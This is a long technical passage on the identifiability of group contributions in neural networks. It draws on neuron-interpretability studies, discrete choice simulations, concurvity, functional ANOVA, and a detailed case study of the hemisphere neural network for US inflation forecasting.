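Merry and colleagues state that their criterion is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. Their later conclusion that dense networks "are not inherently explainable" is therefore too strong. A dense network might even meet the criterion. Suppose the one above has learned to compute 2a + b² from two of its inputs and to ignore the other two. An analyst could treat the whole network as a single part, claim that it computes 2a + b², and support this by comparing outputs over the relevant range. Comparisons like this count as evidence under the criterion, so the network seems to pass.

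A model can also be readable without separable groups. Merry and colleagues give a full explanation of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They sort its 12 predictors into four groups, including demographics and biomarkers. But the model also has three interaction terms, and at least two of them, age with diabetes and age with systolic blood pressure, combine predictors from different groups. A reader can still follow the model because there are only three interactions and each has a name.

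### When a dense network learns a separable function

The main objection to arguing from wiring is that dense wiring allows interactions without requiring them, as the network that learned 2a + b² illustrates. If the trained function contains no interaction between the labour market and prices, the uniqueness proof applies to it. The labour market then has an identified contribution, even if every hidden unit mixes the two groups, and an analyst can find it by varying the labour-market inputs at fixed prices. But someone has to check that a dense network's trained function has no such interaction, whereas a split network's wiring ensures this for any weights.

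The weights alone are a poor guide to how much a dense network's outputs depend on interactions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, discuss large effective weights between parts of a model that never interact on the data, which suggest a role the connection does not have. Researchers studying Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had earlier found many effective weights that went unused across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). A forecasting network could likewise have a large weight on the combination of tight labour markets and collapsing energy prices, even if the two never occur together in the data. Counting nonzero weights would then overstate how much the model's forecasts depend on interactions.

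Training can also sort the units themselves by input. In *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) gave an image classifier two or three pictures at once, with one output for each, and trained each output to classify its own picture. The pictures entered the first layer together, and no wiring kept them apart afterwards. The network was convolutional, meaning that its units take small patches of an image as input, so it was not strictly dense. After training, the researchers varied one picture while holding the others fixed and measured how each of the network's 8,190 units responded. Almost every unit responded to one picture and hardly at all to the others.

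But the set-up strongly encouraged separation because Havasi and colleagues sampled the pictures independently, which made features of one picture useless for classifying another. As they increased the fraction of training examples that used the same picture twice, the subnetworks shared more features. In a comparison network, several outputs that shared a single picture made nearly identical predictions.

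*Towards efficient feature sharing in MIMO architectures* (2022), a later paper on the same design, shows that one added step can remove the separation. The step, called unmixing, extracts each picture's own version of the shared features. With unmixing, all the subnetworks used every feature, and performance became unstable and generally worse.

An inflation model has one output, to which every group contributes, and its labour and price series tend to move together. It therefore lacks both conditions that kept the pictures separate, so the 2020 result gives little reason to expect a dense forecasting network to sort its units by group. The same measurement would still be useful, because an analyst could vary the labour-market inputs, hold prices fixed and see which units respond.

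### Neurons with one job

More recent evidence comes mainly from language models, which contain fully connected blocks whose hidden units researchers call neurons. For several years, the usual view was that most neurons are unreadable mixtures. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in a vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

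In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such cases. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to establish the earlier view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that a neuron of this kind responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

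A "neuron pole" is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch.

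Two more studies followed in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, but some had a mixture of roles.

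*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

A convincing description is not always evidence of a real role. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random, untrained weights. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and to ask whether the evidence could single out one explanation at all. The 95% figure is better evidence than a plausible label alone because it reflects accurate predictions of when a neuron will fire.

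Even if most neurons do have one job, this would not tell the user how much the labour market contributed, because a neuron with one clear job can depend on several groups of inputs. For example, the introduction's unit ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) represents a tight labour market combined with high energy prices, and an economist might reasonably label it "overheating". But its whole contribution is an interaction between the two, so the labour market's share still depends on the rule used to divide that contribution.

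Similarly, one of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect on the output is easy to state, but the effect alone does not show which of these two unrelated topics produced it.

Researchers can also trace which neurons led to a particular output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing neurons gives accounts as sparse as tracing the features that a separately trained model extracts. Tigges and colleagues likewise distinguish a neuron's roles by the neurons that drive it and those that use its output. Such tracing may well show which inputs mattered for a single prediction, but unless the function is separable, it doesn't give the labour market one curve that holds for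 all predictions, as a branch does.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one class of neurons and raise the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has many more neurons.

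A dense forecasting network with three layers of 400 units is tiny in comparison, and none of these studies tested one. But even if every neuron in a large language model had exactly one function, a complete explanation of a single prediction would have many more terms than the regression with 10,000 coefficients. A reader would still have to sort the neurons into groups, and dense wiring doesn't show which ones belong together.

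## What happens when groups share inputs or are correlated

The uniqueness proof in the previous section requires that no input belong to two groups and that enough combinations of labour-market and price readings be possible. Transport researchers have tested what happens when groups share inputs, using simulated data for which they knew the right answer.

### A simulation with shared inputs

A choice model predicts which option a person will pick, such as the bus or the car. It gives each option a score, called its utility, and the probability of picking an option rises with its score. In the traditional version, the utility is a linear function of cost, travel time and similar inputs. Planners divide the time coefficient by the cost coefficient to work out how much a traveller would pay to save an hour.

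Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, added a neural network to this formula:

```
utility = (linear function of one set of inputs) + (network output for another set)
```

No input belongs to both sets. The researchers interpret only the linear coefficients and use the network to capture effects that the linear part would miss.

To test the design, they simulated choices between two options, with a random term and this true utility:

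```
−1 × p + 0.5 × a + 0.5 × b + 1 × q × c
```

The simulation used 100 data sets, each with 1,000 choices for training and 200 for testing. In the disjoint model, p, a and b entered the linear part, while q and c entered a network with 25 hidden units. In the overlapping model, all five inputs entered both parts. The comparison also included a linear model without a network and a reference model that used the true formula.

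| Model | Average error, coefficient of p | Average error, coefficient of a | Average error, ratio of the two | Correct test predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% | 77% |
| Disjoint inputs | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% | 76% |
| Linear only | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | 66% |
| Overlapping inputs | 60% | 74% | 460% | 75% |

The overlapping model predicted almost as well as the disjoint one, but its coefficients were unreliable. As with any shared input, a term such as 3p can move between the two parts without changing a prediction. The 460% may partly reflect runs in which the estimated coefficient of a, the denominator of the ratio, was close to zero. But significance tests lead to the same conclusion. The estimated ratio was statistically compatible with the true one in 94% of runs with disjoint inputs and 37% of runs with overlapping inputs.

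The simulation favours the disjoint model because q and c interact only with each other, as that model assumes. A second, harder simulation used travellers' characteristics from a real Swiss survey and included powers and products of them in the utility, with true coefficients of −1 for travel time and −2 for cost. The disjoint model estimated −1.01 and −1.99, a cost-to-time ratio of 1.96. A linear model that included the characteristics estimated −0.65 and −1.63, a ratio of 2.50. This comparison did not include an overlapping model.

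On the survey's actual answers, for which the true coefficients are unknown, the ratio of the cost coefficient to the time coefficient was 0.52 in the linear model, 0.78 in the overlapping model, and 0.88 and 0.94 in two disjoint models. The usual standard errors do not reveal the ambiguity, since the time coefficient's standard error was almost the same in the overlapping model (0.049) as in the linear one (0.051).

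### Interactions of a fixed form

Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that disjoint input sets rule out plausible interactions. If income enters the network and travel time enters the linear part, income can change how much a traveller likes trains in general, but not how much that traveller minds a slow train. They add that the choice of which inputs go in which part is arbitrary. Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021), in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*, object instead that the design provides coefficients for only some of the inputs.

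The alternative that Han and colleagues propose, TasteNet, uses the network to set the coefficients. In their simulation it had this form, apart from a constant for each option:

```
utility = β(income, job, working hours) × time − cost
```

Here β is the output of a network that takes only the traveller's characteristics as inputs. Those characteristics can change the effect of travel time in any way, but the effect remains proportional to time. The modeller can also force β to be zero or negative, so that no traveller prefers a longer trip.

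Han and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 simulated choices, in which the time coefficient depended on income, full-time work, flexible hours and each pair of these. On average, the model's estimate of what an hour was worth to a traveller was off by 0.3%. A logit model with the correct formula was off by 0.5%, and two that left out some of the interactions were off by about 10%. So the network learned the interactions without the modeller having to list them.

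The coefficient is identified because the model fixes the form of the interaction. If two people have the same characteristics and face different travel times, the difference in utility due to time, divided by the difference in time, is β. But the product of β and time depends on both groups of inputs, so it is not the contribution of either one. And if the model also has a separate term for characteristics alone, the division between the two terms depends on where we start measuring time:

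```
β × time = β × (time − 30) + 30 × β
```

If we measure travel time from 30 minutes instead of zero, 30β moves into the term for characteristics, and no prediction changes.

### Groups that nearly predict each other

Keeping the sets disjoint may not be enough if they are strongly correlated. Sifringer and colleagues tested this by replacing q with a mixture of q and p, so that an input to the network was correlated with an input to the linear part. Up to a correlation of 0.4, the disjoint model did practically as well as the true formula. Up to 0.8, its coefficients were still better than those of the linear models. Above 0.8, the correlation did more damage than leaving out the interaction.

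A small example shows the mechanism. Let x₁ be a labour-market series and x₃ a price series, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. Two additive networks make these predictions:

```
network 1:   x₁ + x₃
network 2:   2x₁ + 0
```

In a month when x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.9, the networks predict 1.9 and 2.0, but the labour market's sub-output is 1 in the first network and 2 in the second. The predictions differ by x₁ − x₃, which has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02 and a standard deviation of only 0.14.

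If network 1 is exactly right and the outcome includes noise with a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1 for network 1 and 1.02 for network 2. That difference is hard to detect with a few hundred observations. Even in a linear regression with 200 observations, each coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.5, compared with 0.07 if the inputs were uncorrelated.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity, the nonlinear counterpart of collinearity in regression. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines concurvity as the case where a sum of functions of the other inputs can approximate some function of one input. A modeller can then add that function to one sub-output and subtract its approximation from the others with little effect on the predictions.

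The uniqueness proof still holds for the two networks in principle, if every labour reading can occur with every price reading. But correlation weakens the step that fixes prices at a single level B₀ and compares all labour readings there. When x₃ is 0, x₁ typically lies within 0.14 of 0, although it ranges from about −2 to 2 across the sample. Comparing the labour market's sub-output at −2 and at 2 therefore takes a chain of about fourteen short comparisons, each at a different price level.

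The proof also assumes that both networks make exactly the same predictions, but here they differ by up to 0.14 in either direction. Each short comparison can therefore be off by up to 0.28, and over fourteen comparisons these errors can add up to about 4 points. As x₁ goes from −2 to 2, the sub-output rises by 4 in the first network and by 8 in the second, a difference of the same size.

Checking the correlations between inputs does not always reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the first input is a normally distributed number Z, and the second input and the target both equal |Z|. The two inputs are uncorrelated, but a branch that reads Z can compute |Z| itself. When Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model on such data, the correlation between its two sub-outputs was 0.92.

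A flexible network can also create concurvity in a small sample. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies models that add the effect of an image, such as a brain scan, to the effects of recorded facts such as age and sex. The scan and the record of a person's sex are separate inputs, but a network can often infer sex from the scan. A large network may reproduce the effect of sex at every training point, even if it could not in the whole population. Any part of that effect can then move into the image's sub-output without changing the training error.

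In their simulations, a network with about 21,000 parameters recovered the true effect of the image only in larger samples. Pfeuffer and colleagues recovered it with less data by training the network, then refitting only its last layer, together with the recorded facts, on new data. When the image encoded the other input perfectly, no amount of data separated their effects.

Crediting the wrong group also harms prediction if the correlation later changes. Pfeuffer and colleagues resampled thousands of British brain scans so that age was associated with the outcome in training but not in testing. A network given only the scans absorbed part of the effect of age. Its AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Adding age as a separate term recovered most of the loss, as long as they refitted the last layer on data not used to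 train the rest of the network.

Larger samples can tolerate more correlation between inputs. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, where the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. Four quite different fitting methods produced curves that were similar where data were plentiful but diverged in the tails. Di Cecco cautions that the agreement may partly reflect the methods' shared bias towards smooth curves. But a correlation of 0.8 raises the standard error of a linear coefficient by only about two thirds, so with this many districts the data probably do determine the main shape of the curves. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the tails.

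### Rules for dividing what groups share

If the inputs overlap or nearly overlap, a modeller can still make the sub-outputs unique by restricting them, for example by limiting the functions each branch can compute. Siems and colleagues discuss NeuralProphet, a forecasting model that adds a daily cycle to a weekly one. Both cycles depend on the same input, time, and any daily cycle also repeats every week, so the weekly part could in principle contain the whole daily part.

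By default, though, the weekly part consists of three waves, with periods of 7, 3.5 and 2.3 days, and the daily part has no period longer than a day, so no part of the pattern can shift from one to the other. Siems and colleagues found that this default fitted their test series poorly. With 400 waves in each part, the fit improved, but the two parts contained large oscillations that cancelled each other.

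Their remedy adds a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant times the average absolute correlation between sub-outputs. This removed the cancelling oscillations with little loss of accuracy. However, the penalty selects one of many possible explanations, which may not be the true one. When two inputs were identical, the penalty pushed the model to use only one of them, and the random starting weights determined which. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the penalty would favour network 2, whose second sub-output is constant, even if network 1 were correct.

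Orthogonalisation instead gives the shared part to a group that the modeller chooses. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein use it in semi-structured regression, which adds a simple term, such as a linear function, to the output of a deep network. The method regresses each of the network's last-layer outputs on the simple term's inputs and keeps only the residuals, so the network's contribution is uncorrelated with those inputs. In Sifringer's overlapping model, this would have prevented 3p from moving into the network.

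The choice of which group to favour can matter a great deal. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₃, again with a correlation of 0.99, and take the month in which x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0.9:

| Rule | Labour sub-output | Price sub-output | Labour's points that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effects | x₁ | x₃ | 1.00 |
| Shared part goes to prices | x₁ − 0.99x₃ | 1.99x₃ | 0.11 |
| Shared part goes to labour | 1.99x₁ | x₃ − 0.99x₁ | 1.99 |

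Each of the three rows adds up to 1.9. In the second row, the labour market's sub-output is identified, but it depends on prices as well as on its own group's inputs.

Pfeuffer and colleagues call x₁ the direct effect and x₁ − 0.99x₃ the residual effect, and show that orthogonalisation recovers the residual effect. Which effect is the right answer depends on the question. If sex affects the brain and the brain affects drinking, a researcher may or may not want to count the part of the brain's effect that sex explains. The user in the inflation example would probably want the direct effect, which orthogonalisation does not provide.

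### Functional ANOVA

A more general set of rules comes from functional ANOVA, which writes a function as a constant, plus an effect for each input alone, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on up to all the inputs together. With two inputs, there are four terms:

```
f(x₁, x₂) = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)
```

The last term shares inputs with the others, so without further conditions the division is arbitrary. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, illustrate this with a function that one can write in two ways:

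```
x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)
```

On the left, x₁ by itself appears to raise the prediction, and on the right it appears to lower it.

The standard remedy is to make the terms unique by requiring every term except the constant to average to zero over each of its inputs, with any other inputs held fixed. The constant is then the average of f. To find f₁, we average f over x₂ at each value of x₁ and subtract the constant. We find f₂ the same way, averaging over x₁ instead. The interaction is what remains of f after we subtract the constant, f₁ and f₂.

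The result depends on which averages we use. Let the inputs be independent, let x₁ average 0, and let m be the average of x₂. Averaging f over x₂ gives x₁ + m + mx₁, and the constant is m, so f₁ is (1 + m)x₁. For three values of m, the terms are:

| Average of x₂ | Constant | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 2x₁ | x₂ − 1 | x₁(x₂ − 1) |
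| −2 | −2 | −x₁ | x₂ + 2 | x₁(x₂ + 2) |

The first and last rows are the two sides of the equation from Park and colleagues, each correct for a different distribution of x₂. If x₁ is labour-market tightness and x₂ is energy prices, adding a decade of expensive energy to the data could move us from the first row to the second and double the effect of labour-market tightness, even though the model has not changed. Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, state this dependence and use the observed distribution of each input.

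Additive functions don't have this problem. If f is g(x₁) + h(x₂), then f₁ is g minus its average, whatever the distribution of x₂. A new distribution can change only the constants, which the uniqueness proof does not determine.

The same averaging can handle a shared trend, such as the one in the hemisphere neural network. At each date, we average the labour branch over all labour-market readings, subtract that average from the branch, and do the same for the other branches. We put the averages into a separate trend term. The subtraction removes any function of the date that could be moved from one branch to another, so all the resulting terms are identified.

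This rule assigns the trend to neither labour nor prices. To assign it to one of them, the modeller needs an economic argument, or can supply the date to only that branch. The averaging also evaluates the branch at combinations of inputs that never occurred, such as labour-market data from 2020 paired with a date in 1985.

### The terms of a dense network

Functional ANOVA applies to any function whose averages exist, including a dense network's prediction. So for a given input distribution, a dense network also has unique ANOVA terms, even though its hidden units do not correspond to them.

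The difficulty is the number of terms, which can reach 2ᵖ for a function of p inputs, or 1,024 for 10 inputs. In a dense network, every unit can contribute to every term. Park, Kim and Kim avoid most of the terms by training a network in which each unit ends up using only a few inputs. A unit with three inputs can contribute to at most eight terms, and they computed the terms for models with 100 inputs in a few seconds.

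In practice, many of the terms may be tiny. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs often captured most of the variation in a model's output on the data sets they tried. Keeping only those effects and the constant would still leave 20,101 terms for a model with 200 inputs.

But a user who asks only about the labour market does not need a separate term for every input. If we put all the labour-market series in one group and everything else in another, there are four terms: a constant, labour, everything else, and the interaction between the two. The nine groups in Montes-Galdón's model of trend inflation produce 512 terms. So the number of terms is manageable for a question about groups, and the larger problems are the interaction and the choice of distribution.

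Shapley values do not remove the second problem. When the inputs are independent, Shapley values divide each interaction term equally among the inputs involved. In the table above, with x₁ and x₂ both equal to 1, the share of x₁ for the same model and the same month is 1.5 if x₂ averages 0, 2 if it averages 1, and 0.5 if it averages −2.

The averages so far were calculated as if the inputs were independent, which economic series rarely are. In 2007, Giles Hooker proposed a version for dependent inputs. It requires each term to be uncorrelated, under the actual joint distribution, with every function of only some of that term's inputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and their correlation is 0.5. The product x₁x₂ then averages 0.5, so x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has a constant of 0.5, single-input effects x₁ and x₂, and an interaction of x₁x₂ − 0.5.

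Under this rule, two single-input effects may be correlated. An additive function such as x₁ + x₃ therefore keeps x₁ and x₃ as its terms even when the inputs are strongly correlated, whereas orthogonalisation would have moved the part they share into one of the two terms.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues construct these terms explicitly for continuous inputs. They assume that the inputs fill a box and that their density, which measures how likely each combination is, stays above some positive number everywhere in it. Each building block is a product of polynomials that average zero over the box, divided by the density of the inputs in that product. Averaging over the data cancels the density, so the blocks meet the conditions under any form of dependence that satisfies the assumptions. The theory does not cover a distribution that rules out part of the box, such as one in which a tight labour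 market never occurs with falling prices.

Even when every combination of inputs is possible, rare combinations make the terms hard to estimate. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes, 2026) bounds how much the terms of an additive function can change for a given change in its predictions, using only the lowest and highest values of the input density.

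If two inputs between 0 and 1 have a joint density of 1.99 where both are above or both are below one half, and 0.01 elsewhere, the bound allows the squared errors in the two terms to add up to nearly 400 times the mean squared error in the predictions. The ratio is 100 when the first term's error steps from −1 to 1 at one half and the second's steps from 1 to −1. These errors cancel for 99.5% of the observations, so the mean squared error in the predictions is only 0.02, while the squared errors in the terms add up to 2.

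## A worked case: the hemisphere neural network for inflation

The hemisphere neural network (HNN) has both of the complications just described. Its groups share an input, the date, and its economic series tend to move together. Goulet Coulombe started from the Phillips curve and added the prices of commodities such as oil to its two terms, expectations and the output gap:

```
next quarter's inflation = θ × expectations + γ × output gap + ζ × commodity prices + noise
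```

Expectations and the output gap, unlike the price of oil, can't be observed directly. Surveys record what some people expect over some horizon. Economists usually estimate the gap by drawing a smooth trend through GDP or unemployment and measuring the distance from it. Gaps estimated this way have done little to help predict inflation in recent decades, and many economists concluded that γ had fallen almost to zero. Goulet Coulombe points out that a badly measured gap could produce the same result. The HNN therefore learns its own gap during training, as whatever function of the activity data best helps to predict inflation, instead of taking a ready-made one as an input.

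### Data, branches and training

Most of the data come from FRED-QD, a public database of 248 quarterly US series that starts in 1960. The main target is consumer price inflation one quarter ahead. Goulet Coulombe uses about a hundred series and gives long-run expectations a branch of their own:

| Branch | Inputs | Number of series |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run expectations | the date only | none |
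| Short-run expectations | surveys of households and forecasters, past inflation, detailed price indexes | 27 |
| Output gap | employment, hours, vacancies, industrial production, national accounts | 72 |
| Commodity prices | oil, gas and metals | 4 |

In the plain HNN, the last three branches also take the date as an input. Each series enters as four lags and three moving averages, so the 72 activity series become 504 inputs.

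Each branch contains an ordinary dense network with five layers of 400 ReLU units. The branches share their processing weights, which reduces the number of parameters. Sharing them does not mix the input groups, because each branch still takes only its own group's data as input.

The model has over 2 million parameters by Goulet Coulombe's count, but the data cover only 234 quarters, from mid-1961 to the end of 2019. Such a network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including the noise. To limit overfitting, Goulet Coulombe fits the weights on a random 85% of the quarters, drawn in blocks of six, and uses the other 15% to decide when to stop training. For forecasting, he repeats this with 50 random splits and averages the results. The average is still separable, because averaging each branch's sub-outputs over the 50 networks and then adding up the branches gives the same result.

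Sub-outputs for a past quarter can be misleading if the network was trained on that quarter. Suppose a hurricane adds a percentage point to inflation in one quarter. A network trained on that quarter can attribute the increase to something unusual in the quarter's employment data, and the extra point then appears in the estimated output gap. A network trained without the quarter cannot do this, so Goulet Coulombe trains 300 networks on different splits of the data and computes each quarter's sub-outputs using only the networks that held it out, about 45 per quarter.

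The price of this method is that different networks supply the sub-outputs for different quarters. The uniqueness proof applies to each network and to the average of all 300, but a change in the historical series between two quarters may partly reflect a change of networks. (After 2019, every network contributes, because none of them trained on those quarters.)

### Separating the gap from its coefficient

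The version of the network that splits the gap's contribution into a gap and a coefficient is called HNN-F. It treats short-run expectations and commodity prices the same way:

```
prediction = L(t) + θ(t) × E(prices, surveys) + γ(t) × G(activity) + ζ(t) × C(commodities)
```

Here t is the date, L is the long-run trend, and G is the gap. Each function is a separate network. The networks for E, G and C have three layers of 400 units and no longer take the date as an input. The three coefficient networks take only the date and have layers of 100 units.

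The branches in this version no longer share weights, so the size of a group matters. Early stopping tends to leave every input with a small weight. If the inputs were uncorrelated and had equal weights, the branch with 72 activity series would have 18 times the variance of the branch with four commodity series. To prevent this, Goulet Coulombe divides each input by the square root of the number of variables in its group. When groups are strongly correlated, scaling choices like this can affect how much of the prediction the network attributes to each group.

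Three changes to the gap and its coefficient leave every prediction the same:

| Change | What happens | How HNN-F settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the signs of γ and G | the product stays the same | γ cannot be negative |
| Halve γ and double G | the product stays the same | G gets the same standard deviation as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gap |
| Add 1 to G and subtract γ(t) from L(t) | γ(t) moves from the trend to the gap's contribution | the contributions average zero over the sample |

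Without a sign rule, a boom could appear as a large negative gap with a negative coefficient. But the rule also means that HNN-F cannot estimate a Phillips curve that slopes the wrong way. If strong activity data predicted low inflation, G would flip sign. A positive γ is therefore not evidence for the theory, and one has to check that G rises in conditions economists would recognise as a boom. The scale rule likewise makes the typical size of the gap a convention, so it cannot show whether true gaps are larger or smaller than the CBO estimates.

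### What can move into the trend

The last row of the table shows that L(t) is not identified, although Goulet Coulombe writes that it is, on the grounds that nothing multiplies it. Suppose γ was 1 in the 1970s and 0.25 in the 2010s. Adding 1 to G raises the gap's contribution by 1 point in the 1970s and by 0.25 points in the 2010s. If L(t) falls by the same amounts, no forecast changes. The same is possible for E and C.

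Whether making the contribution average zero resolves this ambiguity depends on the method, which Goulet Coulombe does not specify. One method subtracts the average from the finished contribution. In the example, if the two decades were the whole sample, the contribution would still be 0.375 points higher in the 1970s and 0.375 points lower in the 2010s than without the added 1, so part of the difference between the decades could belong to either the gap or the trend. The other method shifts G itself until γ(t) × G averages zero and puts the matching multiple of γ(t) into L(t). This resolves the ambiguity because only one shift makes the average zero.

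Even then, zero means "average for the sample", whereas the CBO's zero is meant to mark output exactly at the economy's potential. A statement such as "the gap was slightly negative in the mid-2010s" therefore depends on where we put the zero. The size of a change in G from one quarter to another depends on the scale we choose, but not on the zero.

The plain HNN's sub-outputs are less fully determined, because its branches share the date as an input and making their averages zero rules out only constant shifts between them. For example, a line that falls from +1 point in 1961 to −1 point in 2019 averages zero. Adding it to the output gap's sub-output and subtracting it from the long-run trend would not change the predictions, but it would make activity look more inflationary in the 1960s and less so in the 2010s.

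Another difficulty is that each date occurs only once. The data contain one set of activity readings for the first quarter of 1985, and cannot show what inflation would have been in that quarter with a different labour market. In principle, a function of the date alone could reproduce the whole history of inflation and leave no variation for the other branches to explain. Early stopping discourages this, and so do the held-out blocks, because a function that memorises individual quarters will predict a missing year and a half badly. The split between the trend and everything else therefore depends partly on how smooth training keeps the functions of time.

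Goulet Coulombe calls the contributions "completely identified", unlike the gaps and coefficients. Their sign and scale are identified, but their slow movements are not, because a smooth function of the date can absorb them. Such a function can't absorb a jump that takes two or three quarters, so the HNN's account of 2021 is less exposed to this problem than its finding that activity added much more to inflation in the 1970s and 1980s than it has since.

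### Forecasts with and without 2020

Goulet Coulombe tested forecasts from about 2008 to late 2021, re-estimating the networks once a year on the data up to that point. The comparison models included a dense network with the same inputs and settings, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), an autoregression that uses the last four values of inflation, simple averages of past inflation, and several Phillips curve models. One Phillips curve model, PC+, combines past inflation with the CBO gap, oil prices and survey expectations. It uses the latest revision of the CBO gap, an advantage that no forecaster had at the time. Another, by Joshua Chan, Gary Koop and Simon Potter (CKP), extracts its gap from unemployment.

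With 2020 excluded, the HNN and HNN-F reduced the root mean squared error by 10% to 25%, apparently relative to the autoregression. The closest competitors were average inflation over the previous ten years, PC+ and sometimes the random forest. With 2020 included, large errors offset the gains. After the first lockdowns, both networks forecast much lower inflation than actually occurred. The errors were smaller for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy.

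Leaving out the worst year after seeing the results would normally be suspicious. Goulet Coulombe defends it with a version of HNN-F that also predicts how large its own error is likely to be. An extra branch produces a number h for each quarter, and training minimises the sum over all quarters of:

```
error²/h + h
```

If errors are typically 2 points, the loss is 4 + 1 = 5 when h is 1, 1 + 4 = 5 when h is 4, and 2 + 2 = 4 when h is 2, the correct value. So h tends towards the typical error in similar conditions.

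Using data only up to 2019, this version predicted far larger errors for the last two quarters of 2020 than any it had estimated for the 1970s. By early 2021 the predicted errors were small again, and the 2% inflation target lay outside a band of one h on either side of the forecast. A forecaster could therefore have decided in advance to discard the 2020 forecasts and keep those for 2021, which is a reasonable defence of the exclusion. However, the extra branch takes all the economic groups as inputs, so it does not separate their effects on uncertainty.

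The comparison with the dense network matters most for separability, and Goulet Coulombe proposes it as an implicit test of the restriction. In 2021, the dense network also forecast the rise in inflation, but its forecasts were volatile and either too high or too low. The plain HNN was very accurate for headline and core inflation, and HNN-F fell between the plain HNN and PC+. For average inflation over the coming year, the neural networks forecast about 4% for the period from late 2020 to autumn 2021, while PC+ forecast about 2.5% and CKP forecast less than the target.

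Separate groups may well have made the forecasts steadier, but they were not necessary for predicting higher inflation. The dense networks in Montes-Galdón's model of trend inflation produced a similar prediction. In early 2021, the forward-looking version forecast inflation of close to 4% over the next year, while professional forecasters expected 2.2% and actual inflation turned out to be 7.3%. Goulet Coulombe's test also contains only about fifty quarterly forecasts when 2020 is excluded, and very few of them cover the rise in inflation.

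### Forecasts after 2021

In the SUERF policy brief, Goulet Coulombe extended the results to mid-2022. The networks missed the jump in inflation in early 2022, which the brief attributes to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. For the second quarter, HNN-F forecast 6% and the plain HNN 6.7%, roughly in line with professional forecasters. For the third quarter, HNN-F forecast 5.5%, one percentage point above the professionals' median, and the plain HNN's forecast was considerably higher. The brief warned that, because of cheaper energy and a strong dollar, inflation was more likely to fall below the forecasts than to exceed them.

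*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period and treats each forecast as an investment. The return in each quarter is the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it is higher when gains are steadier. The Sortino ratio instead divides the average return by the typical size of the negative returns, counting all other returns as zero.

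For US inflation since 2007, the HNN matched professional forecasters on average return and clearly beat them on risk-adjusted return. Its return also stayed positive after 2021, when most machine learning models failed. In a second comparison, over many targets and horizons, the HNN had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 and BART, a tree-based method, had 0.97, while both had a Sortino ratio of 1.62. The HNN did best at forecasting the whole range of likely outcomes.

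These results make it less likely that the HNN was just lucky in 2021, although they come from the model's inventor. They don't show how much of the success comes from keeping the input groups separate, because the name HNN now covers several designs, including some with a branch for volatility.

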